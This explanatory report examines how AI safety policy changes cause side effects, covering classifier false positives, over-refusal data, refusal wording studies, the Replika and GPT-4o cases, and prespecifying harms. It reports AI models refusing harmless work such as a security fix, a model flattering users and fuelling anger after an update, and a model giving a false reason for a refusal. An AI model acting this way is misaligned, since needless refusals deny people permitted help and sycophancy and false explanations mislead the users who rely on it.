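# Monitoring AI Safety Policies for Unintended Side Effects after Deployment

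## How AI safety policies change and why they affect harmless use

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants decide which requests those systems answer, how fully, and for whom. They revise these decisions often, for instance when a new model can help with cyberattacks that the previous one could not. A *safety policy change* is any deliberate change to what a deployed AI system refuses, blocks, reroutes or says for safety reasons. Because the same system serves everyone, a change meant to prevent some harm also applies to people who were never going to cause or suffer it.

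A *side effect* is any effect of the change other than the one the company made the change to achieve. Side effects can be welcome or unwelcome, and the company may foresee them. If a filter meant to block malware writers also blocks some people who defend against malware, that is a side effect even if the filter's designers predicted it.

### Where a company can change behaviour

There are five main places to make such a change, and the choice matters because each goes wrong in its own way.

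Training is the deepest level at which a developer can make a change. After a language model has absorbed its basic knowledge, the developer shows it good answers and then rewards some of its responses and penalises others. A change here alters the model itself, so it can affect conversations the developer did not have in mind. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model. The update was not a safety policy. Among other things, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Undoing a training change also takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours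 to restore the older version.

System instructions, the text a company places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, are much quicker to change. OpenAI pushed new instructions for GPT-4o late on a Sunday night to limit the damage before it began the full rollback. But one line can change behaviour well outside its subject. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told its programming assistant Claude Code to keep its text short. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. This was also a product change, but an instruction to be careful about medical questions would be delivered the same way.

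A *safety classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI model that screens requests or answers and triggers a block or a reroute. A company can adjust it without changing the main model. Its typical error is the *false positive*, a harmless request that it treats as harmful, often for superficial reasons. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on one such classifier, describes harmless prompts that were flagged because they contained words like "charge", "punish" or "burn it down", or merely discussed a sensitive subject. Some of the apparent errors were arguably correct flags, since the test labelled some prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft as safe. Classifiers can also react to text that the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

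Rerouting sends a request to a different model. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons at length before answering, whichever model the user had picked. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users who didn't ask got no notice. Failures can therefore go unnoticed, because the user still gets an answer, perhaps a stiffer or weaker one, instead of a refusal they could report.

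Account and age rules apply to a person, so a wrong age estimate affects every conversation until the user proves their age, whereas a misfiring classifier may spoil only one request. ChatGPT estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, hours of use and the age of the account, and gives likely minors a version with extra restrictions. When the system is unsure, it defaults to the safer experience, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). That default is defensible, but it restricts some adults by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version, which they can leave only by providing a selfie or an identity document. The estimate can also change over time, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains, so an adult can lose the full version after months of using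 it.

Exemptions are account rules too, and they can create problems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the engineer maintains. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards blocked the repair when the engineer went ahead with it. Applying for an exemption required an identity document and a wait of several business days, with no guarantee of approval. One angry blog post cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an appeal route may be too slow or intrusive for the person who needs it.

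### Refusals, cautious answers and fallbacks

These mechanisms mostly produce one of three results for the user. In a *full refusal*, the model declines the request. In a *partial or cautious answer*, it helps with some of the request and holds back the rest, often by staying general where the user wanted detail. In a *fallback*, the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

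Older safety training pushed models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe completion. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. A refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can earn some of that reward.

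OpenAI gives the example of a request for the exact current, battery, wire length and resistance needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Its older model o3 worked out the numbers. GPT-5 declined to give them, pointed to the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with blank values. In OpenAI's tests GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3 overall, but for a licensed pyrotechnician its answer to this question is plainly worse.

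*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the policy is meant to allow, or needlessly weakening the answer to it. The pyrotechnician's wasted time is a side effect whatever OpenAI intended, but the response counts as over-refusal only if OpenAI wants licensed professionals to get such figures. If OpenAI has decided to withhold them from everybody, the system is working as written and the wasted time is an accepted consequence.

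Fallbacks are less disruptive than refusals, but how much less depends on how they are implemented. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5, for example about virology, the older Opus 5 answers instead, with a notice and a label. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back, so one false positive can lower the quality of later answers. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also bills for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, though only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. It also matters whether users can see that a request has been downgraded. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first downgraded some requests about AI development without telling users, until a backlash covered by Fortune (2026) led the company to be more open about it.

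These differences affect what a company can later measure. Refusals and fallbacks are fairly easy to find in the logs, although a log entry for a fallback doesn't show how much less the weaker answer helped the user. Needlessly cautious answers are harder to find because they look like any other answer.

### Three questions about a policy

People who disagree about a safety policy are often answering different questions: whether it reduced the harm it targets, whether it made the system behave as the policy specifies, and what other effects it had.

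A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. The television station KTNV reported OpenAI figures showing that an updated model gave about 65% fewer undesired or unsafe responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is evidence that the model follows its guidance more closely, weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm, and no evidence about how the update affected a novelist working on a suicide scene. Similarly, techtipsy's argument that criminals will use models without safeguards concerns whether the policy prevents attacks. Even if that argument is wrong, the complaint about blocked defensive work could still be entirely fair.

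Monitoring for side effects means checking what a policy changed beyond what it was meant to change. OpenAI did this, at least in part, for its "safety summaries", a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, everyday chats stayed broadly comparable, and users showed no meaningful preference for replies with or without the feature. These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but an average over everyday chats could still hide a bad effect on the few harmless conversations in which the feature wrongly detects a risk.

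### Why rare harms produce many false positives

Even a classifier that rarely flags harmless conversations by mistake can flag more of them than dangerous ones. Suppose that 15 out of 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags about 14 dangerous conversations (95% of 15) and about 100 harmless ones (1% of 9,985), so only about one in eight flags is correct.

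In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Statisticians call this share the precision. When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. In the example, *f* would have to fall to about 0.14% for half the flags to be right.

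The inputs are plausible. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to KTNV. The share of conversations with such signs is presumably lower. As for the catch rate, Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a system of classifiers blocked over 95% of test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

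A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which conversations are flagged. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless conversations but misses more harmful ones. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught (of 15) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 9,985) | Flags that are right |
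|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | about 15 | about 500 | 1 in 35 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | about 14 | about 100 | 1 in 8 |
| High (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 12 | about 10 | just over half |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches six more dangerous conversations in every 100,000 but also flags nearly 4,000 more harmless ones. Raising it from middle to high removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses about 20 more dangerous conversations in every 100,000. Choosing a threshold is a judgment that depends on what a flag does. For example, 500 false alarms may be acceptable if a flag adds a helpline number below the answer, but even 100 is a lot if it closes the user's account.

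A test set can hide all of this, because when half of its prompts are dangerous and half are harmless, 99% of the same middle-threshold classifier's flags are right. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on Polish-language safety classifiers, discusses a case from real user traffic, where only a few percent of input was harmful. Two broad classifiers had precisions of 11.4% and 31.6%, compared with 77.7% for a classifier that flagged less. Broad classifiers score well on test sets with many harmful prompts, and the paper's own sets were 43.7% and 100% harmful. *Baszta* concludes that both kinds of result are correct for the data they came from, but that a ranking of classifiers on one kind of data may not hold on the other.

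Better engineering helps. Anthropic later built a two-stage system in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system refused 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless conversations, about three in four of its flags would be correct. But for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, only about one flag in fifty would be correct at the same error rate.

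### Why tests before release miss side effects

One reason a policy can look fine in testing and then cause trouble is that developers fill safety tests with hard cases. OpenAI assembled its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." Such a test is a sensible way to find out whether a policy improves dangerous conversations, but it provides little evidence about how the policy affects the thousands of ordinary ones.

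Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the wider problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. They drew on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They note that companies mostly run their pre-release tests in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that no test covers the variety of real use. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that a single default could not suit all of ChatGPT's users, who already numbered 500 million a week.

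Changes also combine, which can make their side effects harder to detect. Each of the candidate improvements in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial alone. The combined model did well in offline tests and in an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of its deployment tests had measured sycophancy. At Anthropic, three overlapping changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 affected different users on different schedules, so the result looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not initially reproduce the faults.

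Some effects may appear only over time. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, argue that tests of single prompts and answers cannot reveal patterns that build up over repeated use, such as growing dependence on a system. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on the size of these effects, but the reasoning seems right, because a test of one answer won't detect a user who gives up on a chatbot after the fourth unhelpful answer.

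Monitoring the system after release is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A safety policy's side effects can fall into several of these, but many concern human factors, or how people and the system interact. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign of neglect. A company often cannot tell from its logs what a user intended, and so whether a flagged request was innocent. It may therefore lack reliable labels for checking its classifier. Workshop participants thought that companies make too little use of the usage data they already hold, and that pop-up surveys mostly draw answers from unhappy people.

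Outsiders can rarely fill the gap. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that model providers collect some information about effects after release but generally do not share it. The NIST report records what practitioners find difficult, but does not estimate how often side effects occur or how much harm they do. Companies can close one of the gaps the NIST report lists themselves. Participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. A company can settle both questions before a policy goes live, but afterwards it can only reconstruct the baseline from whatever it happened to log.

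## Listing the harms a safety policy could cause

A company can set a baseline only for side effects it has thought of, so the first task is to list the plausible ones. A useful entry describes how the policy would cause the harm, who would be harmed and how good the evidence is. A few entries have evidence from experiments, or from comparisons good enough to support a causal claim, but most have only complaints, which can show that a harm exists but not how common it is.

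### Blocked work

Refusals of harmless requests mostly affect people whose ordinary work looks like misuse, such as security engineers, toxicologists and crime novelists. These refusals can also harm people who never use the AI system. If the engineer who writes the techtipsy blog had been unable to write the blocked security fix by hand, the product's users would have stayed exposed to the flaw.

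In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen 3.5 27B on 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, from the XSTest test set. The model fully or partly refused 13.2% of them. Like other tests built from hard cases, this one presumably overstates the refusal rate in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure how much harm each refusal would do, since a user might rephrase the question and carry on or might give up on the task.

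### Vague answers and the wording of refusals

When a policy leads a model to give only general answers, it most harms people who need the detail and can't tell that it is missing. For instance, a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may learn only that some medicines interact.

Research on the wording of refusals suggests why a company might gradually make its refusals vaguer. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating, and also less useful and appropriate. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else. The sample was small, about 105 people according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a paper on what users do after a refusal.

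Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment, in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers gave participants a question and a motive to imagine. For example, a participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or want jokes that could be used to offend people. The chatbot then did one of five things:

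- answered in full
- refused flatly
- refused and gave a reason
- refused but offered related information
- complied in part, with an answer that was deliberately vague or incomplete and never mentioned a refusal.

Participants reacted best to full answers and worst to flat refusals. Partial compliance lowered ratings on positive measures, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants imagined made almost no difference to their reactions.

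The researchers controlled which answer each person saw, so the results are causal evidence that the form of a refusal changes how people rate it. But participants were playing a role and didn't have to rely on the answer afterwards, so their ratings may not reflect the harm a vague answer can do. That harm is greatest when the user doesn't notice that anything is missing, and not noticing would probably raise the rating in a survey taken immediately afterwards.

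Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a frequent chatbot user who, by contrast, preferred hard refusals to soft ones. She called soft refusals "camouflaged", while with hard ones she could at least tell that something she had written had triggered the system. She is only one person, but she had experienced both kinds in conversations that mattered to her.

A model can also disclose what it is leaving out, as GPT-5 did with the pyrotechnician. The closest equivalent in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was the refusal that offered related information. Participants rated it above a flat refusal but below a vague answer, so a company that chooses openness may have to accept somewhat lower satisfaction scores.

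### People in distress

When a message looks like a sign of crisis, or merely a medical question, the model may decline to discuss it and recommend a hotline or a doctor. Some users will take that as a rejection. The risk is greatest for people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get human care or didn't trust the people who provide it.

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, which he found infantilising. A woman who preferred hard refusals had still felt shame the first time she received one. She was also wary of the American crisis line 988, because a call can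 lead to a police visit. One professional said people might feel that the AI "is hanging up on them" if it offered only a crisis number.

Other interviewees defended the referrals. One user had been angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing", and the professionals generally saw referral to a human as the least risky option. In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The ratings averaged 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the middle of the scale. The examples came mostly from bad experiences that people had posted online, and the participants were volunteers. The study is therefore useful for identifying how refusals can hurt people, but not for estimating how often they do. Nobody measured whether refusals affected anyone's health.

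Tang and colleagues note that a California law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. Companies therefore can't drop the hotline number, but they can change the rest of the message.

Barmina and colleagues tried to improve refusals with methods from crisis counselling. Their PsychoSafe template has four parts: a supportive refusal, a small calming or self-help step, a referral and a warm closing. They put the template into a system prompt for Qwen and compared it with a generic prompt on 500 risky requests involving suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. A second AI model graded the answers. The average score was 71.9 out of 100 with the generic prompt and 92.0 with the template, and the share of answers that referred users to outside help rose from 65% to 95%.

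This evidence is weaker than it looks because the grader rewarded referrals and psychological technique, which the prompt had told the model to supply. Part of the gain therefore shows only that the model followed its instructions. Several of the users interviewed also disliked referrals. Barmina and colleagues did not measure effects on users, and they say clearly that their scores are not direct evidence of user safety.

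The kinder prompt also had the side effect of making the model refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, these refusals rose from 13.2% without a system prompt to 24.0% with the PsychoSafe prompt, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0% to 78.5%. Barmina and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the template. That version refused only 3.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but it treated some factual or harmless questions as crises and sometimes responded to victims or witnesses as if they were planning violence. A company that tracked only over-refusal on XSTest would have missed these errors.

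### Unequal refusals

A neutrally worded rule can still affect some groups more than others. Suppose a company tells its model to avoid content that could put people in danger. Criticising the government is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Britain, so the model may refuse more requests about Saudi Arabia, even when the user is safely in Australia. This would mostly harm exiles, activists and journalists.

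Refusals do follow this pattern, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models from six companies requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. When asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about targets in the permissive places and 34% of requests about targets in the restrictive ones. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups when the Board asked for political opinions or for violent content.

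The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the flyer and limerick requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so the gap between places is avoidable.

Some of the models' explanations were false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying that it couldn't produce one about him or any other political leader for use in a protest. But it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and Charles III every time the Board asked. A user who believed the explanation would have no reason to complain about unequal treatment.

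The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, so speech laws are not the whole explanation. Perhaps the model treated anything close to China's territorial claims as sensitive. The study compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't show that any particular policy widened the gap. A company could test this by running the same prompts before and after a policy change.

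Language may also matter. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in the journal *Nature*, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. This is a difference in answers rather than refusals, and the researchers linked it to government influence on training data in other languages. Models can also misread religious and cultural topics. A user told Tang and colleagues that when they reflected on ritual uses of a prayer, ChatGPT responded that it couldn't break curses. Dialect belongs on the list too, since a classifier trained mostly on standard English may misread other varieties, but none of these studies tested this.

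### Moving to other tools and hiding context

Users who are refused an answer can ask another product. If that product is less careful, the policy may have moved the harm or even increased it, while the company's own figures improve. Drug regulators have a similar worry that warnings on antidepressants may deter patients who need treatment.

There is very little evidence on how often refusals lead users to switch to riskier tools. Tang and colleagues interviewed one person who turned to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, but Gemini is not obviously riskier. Kireyev estimates from chat logs that, for about half of the models with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation, but the logs don't show where those users went. None of this research followed people from one product to another, so it can't show what share of users switch, whether they choose riskier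 tools or whether they come to harm there.

Users who keep using the system may tell it less. Someone who learns that mentioning suicidal thoughts brings up a hotline message may leave them out next time and ask only about sleeping pills. The model then has less context in the conversations where context matters most. The evidence for this is indirect. A clinician in the interviews described clients who decide to tell their therapist nothing more after an emergency intervention, and the man who had mentioned his drinking said the refusal left him unsure what the system would do with what he had told it. Neither account shows users hiding things from a chatbot, but it is reasonable to guess that some do. A company should take this possibility seriously because it would look like success, with fewer messages triggering the filter and fewer apparent crises.

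### Sudden changes to a familiar system

Some people use a chatbot as a companion or build their working habits around it. If a policy abruptly changes the chatbot's behavior, they can feel they have lost someone they knew or a tool they depended on.

The best-documented case is Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without alerting users, removed erotic role-play for everyone worldwide. Companions that had played along now replied "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

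De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Negative posts grew by 11 percentage points as a share of all posts. They had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022, and they fell again around a different Replika update in June 2023. De Freitas and colleagues call their evidence causal, which seems fair for the mood of the forums, because these comparisons make it unlikely that the season or updates in general explain the jump.

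The evidence about mental health is more limited. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which cites a Harvard working paper on the change, posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those shares refer to the same set of posts, that is about four posts before the change and about 60 after it. The fivefold rise in share is large, but forum posts are not diagnoses, and upset users may have posted more often. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 users, who on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend. They recruited these users from Replika forums, so the result may not apply to less enthusiastic users.

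OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a larger case with weaker evidence. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This was mainly a product decision, but it was also related to safety because OpenAI had listed less emotional reliance on the model among GPT-5's improvements.

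Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user called the loss "a huge blow to business". Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag over eight months and found that people also objected to changes in the model's behaviour and to how OpenAI managed them. Both studies sampled people who had joined a protest, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the results show what upset these users but not what share of ChatGPT's users felt the same. Reactions may also differ between communities. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), 78.4% of the Japanese posts sampled expressed attachment, compared with 38.2% of the English ones.

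People disagree about whether a company should protect such attachments. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. If so, fixing the problem will cause some grief, but that doesn't justify reducing users' dependence overnight. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts, announced dates and a period in which the old and new models run side by side. The recommendation seems sensible but is untested, and two weeks' notice did not prevent a second dispute in February 2026.

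### Ranking the list

A company can't measure every harm on such a list equally well, so it has to set priorities. It can rank the harms by severity (how badly the harm would affect one person), reach (how many people it would affect), reversibility (whether the company could undo it), and visibility (whether the company would notice it without looking for it). The ranking depends on the policy. The table gives illustrative judgments for a rule that makes a chatbot stop discussing self-harm in detail and offer a crisis number instead.

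| Possible side effect | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in crisis feels rejected and stops seeking help | Very high | Probably small | Often impossible | Low |
| Users stop mentioning suicidal thoughts | High | Unknown | Slow, because trust has to return | Very low |
| Users move to a less careful tool | High for some | Unknown | Hard once they have left | Low |
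| The filter misreads distress in less common languages | High | Depends on the user base | Fixable, but not for those already harmed | Low |
| A familiar companion turns cold | Moderate, sometimes high | Small and concentrated | Partial | High |
| Answers to worried relatives become vague | Moderate | Possibly large | Easy | Low |
| Novelists and researchers meet refusals | Usually low | Moderate | Easy | Fairly high |

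It is better to start with the harms that are both severe and hard to reverse, even if they are rare, and then order the rest by reach. Multiplying the scores together could rank a mild annoyance for millions of people above a few deaths. Reversibility has to describe the harm, not just the policy. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but restoring an old version does not undo harm that someone has already suffered, and it may not bring back users who have left.

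A harm's visibility indicates whether complaints will give warning of it, not how severe it is. Users who have stopped confiding in a chatbot, for example, leave almost no trace, unlike users who lose a favourite model and organise a campaign. A company should therefore focus most of its measurement effort on harms that are severe and hard to see. Displacement and concealment should be near the top of its priorities despite the thin evidence for them, because the evidence would probably be thin even if they were common.

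## Writing down expected effects and limits before launch

*Prespecification* means writing down the expected effects, the measures and the decision rules before anyone can see the results. A company that waits for the results before deciding which harms to measure, and how much of each it can accept, will be tempted to choose measures and limits that favor the policy it has already launched. A ranked list of harms doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't commit the company to anything.

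### What prespecification prevents

Suppose a policy has no effect on any of 20 unrelated measures. Under the usual statistical threshold, each measure has a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. A team that checks all 20 and reports only the best one can mislead people without saying anything false. It can also dismiss a bad result, for instance by deciding that the month before launch was an unusual baseline. That may be true, but the team would probably not have looked for the reason if the result had been good.

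Medical trials give some idea of how much it matters to record expected effects in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes in advance, and 17 of them found a benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered theirs, and only 2 found such a benefit. The later treatments may have been less effective, but 12 of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't registered a different one.

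Social scientists call a detailed version of such a document a pre-analysis plan. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, wrote one for a randomised study of an aid programme in Sierra Leone that tried to give women and other marginalised groups more say in local affairs. They found short-run economic gains but no lasting change in who took part in decisions. They also showed that, without the plan, they could have drawn either of two wrong conclusions, one favourable to aid and one unfavourable. Miguel advises in *A pre-analysis plan example* that plans help most when there are many plausible outcomes and subgroups. A chatbot company with dozens of measures and millions of users has many of both.

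A vague plan does little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied randomised trials in 15 economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, but registration with a detailed plan seemed to reduce it. Somebody also has to check the results against the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered outcomes. They found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction, and that the trial reports contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new. Those plans were mostly public, but a company's plan usually isn't, so the company should at least give a dated copy to someone outside the team that built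 the policy.

Companies that use language models to label conversations can also pick the model and settings that give the most favorable figures. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers fix the settings in advance and commit to a model that doesn't exist yet. In one labelling task, this would have prevented p-hacking in 17 of the 23 combinations of model and settings where it occurred, and in 32 of 44 in another.

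A company can't prespecify effects it didn't foresee, so it also needs an open-ended search, such as reading a random sample of affected conversations every week. It should label what it finds *exploratory*, because anyone who reads enough conversations will find something odd. Miguel and the other researchers on the Sierra Leone study recommend a similar compromise, in which researchers may depart from the plan if they disclose what they planned and when. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) is more sceptical of preregistration, arguing that researchers can show they haven't p-hacked by disclosing all their measures and exclusions and sharing their data. That is a fair point about open science, but a company can't publish its users' private conversations.

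The label describes how strong the evidence is, but the company may have to act at once. If the weekly reading turns up three people who took too much medicine after a refusal, the company should respond first and test the pattern on new data afterwards.

### An invented example: medicine dose limits

Suppose a company's chatbot answers anyone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a common medicine. The company decides that the chatbot should stop giving medicine dose limits in conversations that show signs of distress. The figures below are invented.

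The company first writes down the exact change, in enough detail that a stranger could tell whether a given reply followed the rule. For example, the rule might be that when the distress classifier scores any of the last ten messages above 0.7, the model does not state a maximum or dangerous amount of any medicine. Instead, it tells the user that it is leaving the figure out, suggests the leaflet, a pharmacist or a poison helpline, and continues the conversation. The company also records the launch date and the versions of the model and classifier.

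Continuing the conversation matters because people who mention self-harm to a chatbot are typically expressing distress rather than asking for harmful help, as *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out. A model can refuse to give a dangerous figure and still talk to the person.

The company next writes down the intended effect and its size. It expects the share of at-risk conversations in which the model gives a limit to fall from nearly 100% to under 5%. It also hopes that fewer people will overdose, but it can't observe that directly. In an interview in Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside counted reducing access to a person's preferred method, including overdose, among the most effective ways to prevent suicide. But withholding the limit doesn't reduce access to the pills, and the limit is usually in the leaflet. The company should therefore record the hoped-for reduction in overdoses as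 a guess.

Then the company estimates who else the rule will affect. Each week, the classifier flags 8,000 conversations that include a question about a dose limit. Reviewers read a sample and estimate that about 800 of the 8,000 involve someone at risk. The other 7,200 include about 3,000 from carers, 2,500 from people with long-term pain and 700 from nurses.

A carer might write that she can't cope any more and then ask how much painkiller her father can have tonight. A nurse might describe a patient's death before asking a routine question about another patient. People in pain often sound desperate, and some take several products with the same ingredient, so they need to know the dose limit to stay below it. The rule could cause them the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

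The company also has to put numbers on these worries. Under the old rule, 10% of the flagged carers are still unsure a week later how much they can safely give. The company predicts that this will rise to 12% under the new rule, or about 60 more carers a week. The prediction may be badly wrong, but the company can check it after launch.

Outcomes like this one matter most, but they take a long time to appear. So for each side effect, the company also chooses a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes early and that the company expects to predict the slower outcome.

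| Side effect | Leading indicator | Slower outcome | Largest acceptable worsening of the slower outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers don't know how much they can give | Carer asks again within an hour | Carer still unsure a week later | 3 percentage points |
| Pain patients take too much by accident | Patient suggests a dose and asks the model to confirm it | Accidental overdose within 30 days | None set; doctors review every reported case |
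| Nurses stop relying on the tool | Nurse asks again without the upsetting details | Nurse no longer asks about medicines after eight weeks | 5 percentage points |
| People in distress hide it | User leaves distress out of the next medicine question | Fewer users mention distress over three months | One tenth of the starting rate |
| Users turn to a less careful source | Conversation ends just after the model withholds the limit | User reports asking another chatbot or a forum | 5 percentage points |

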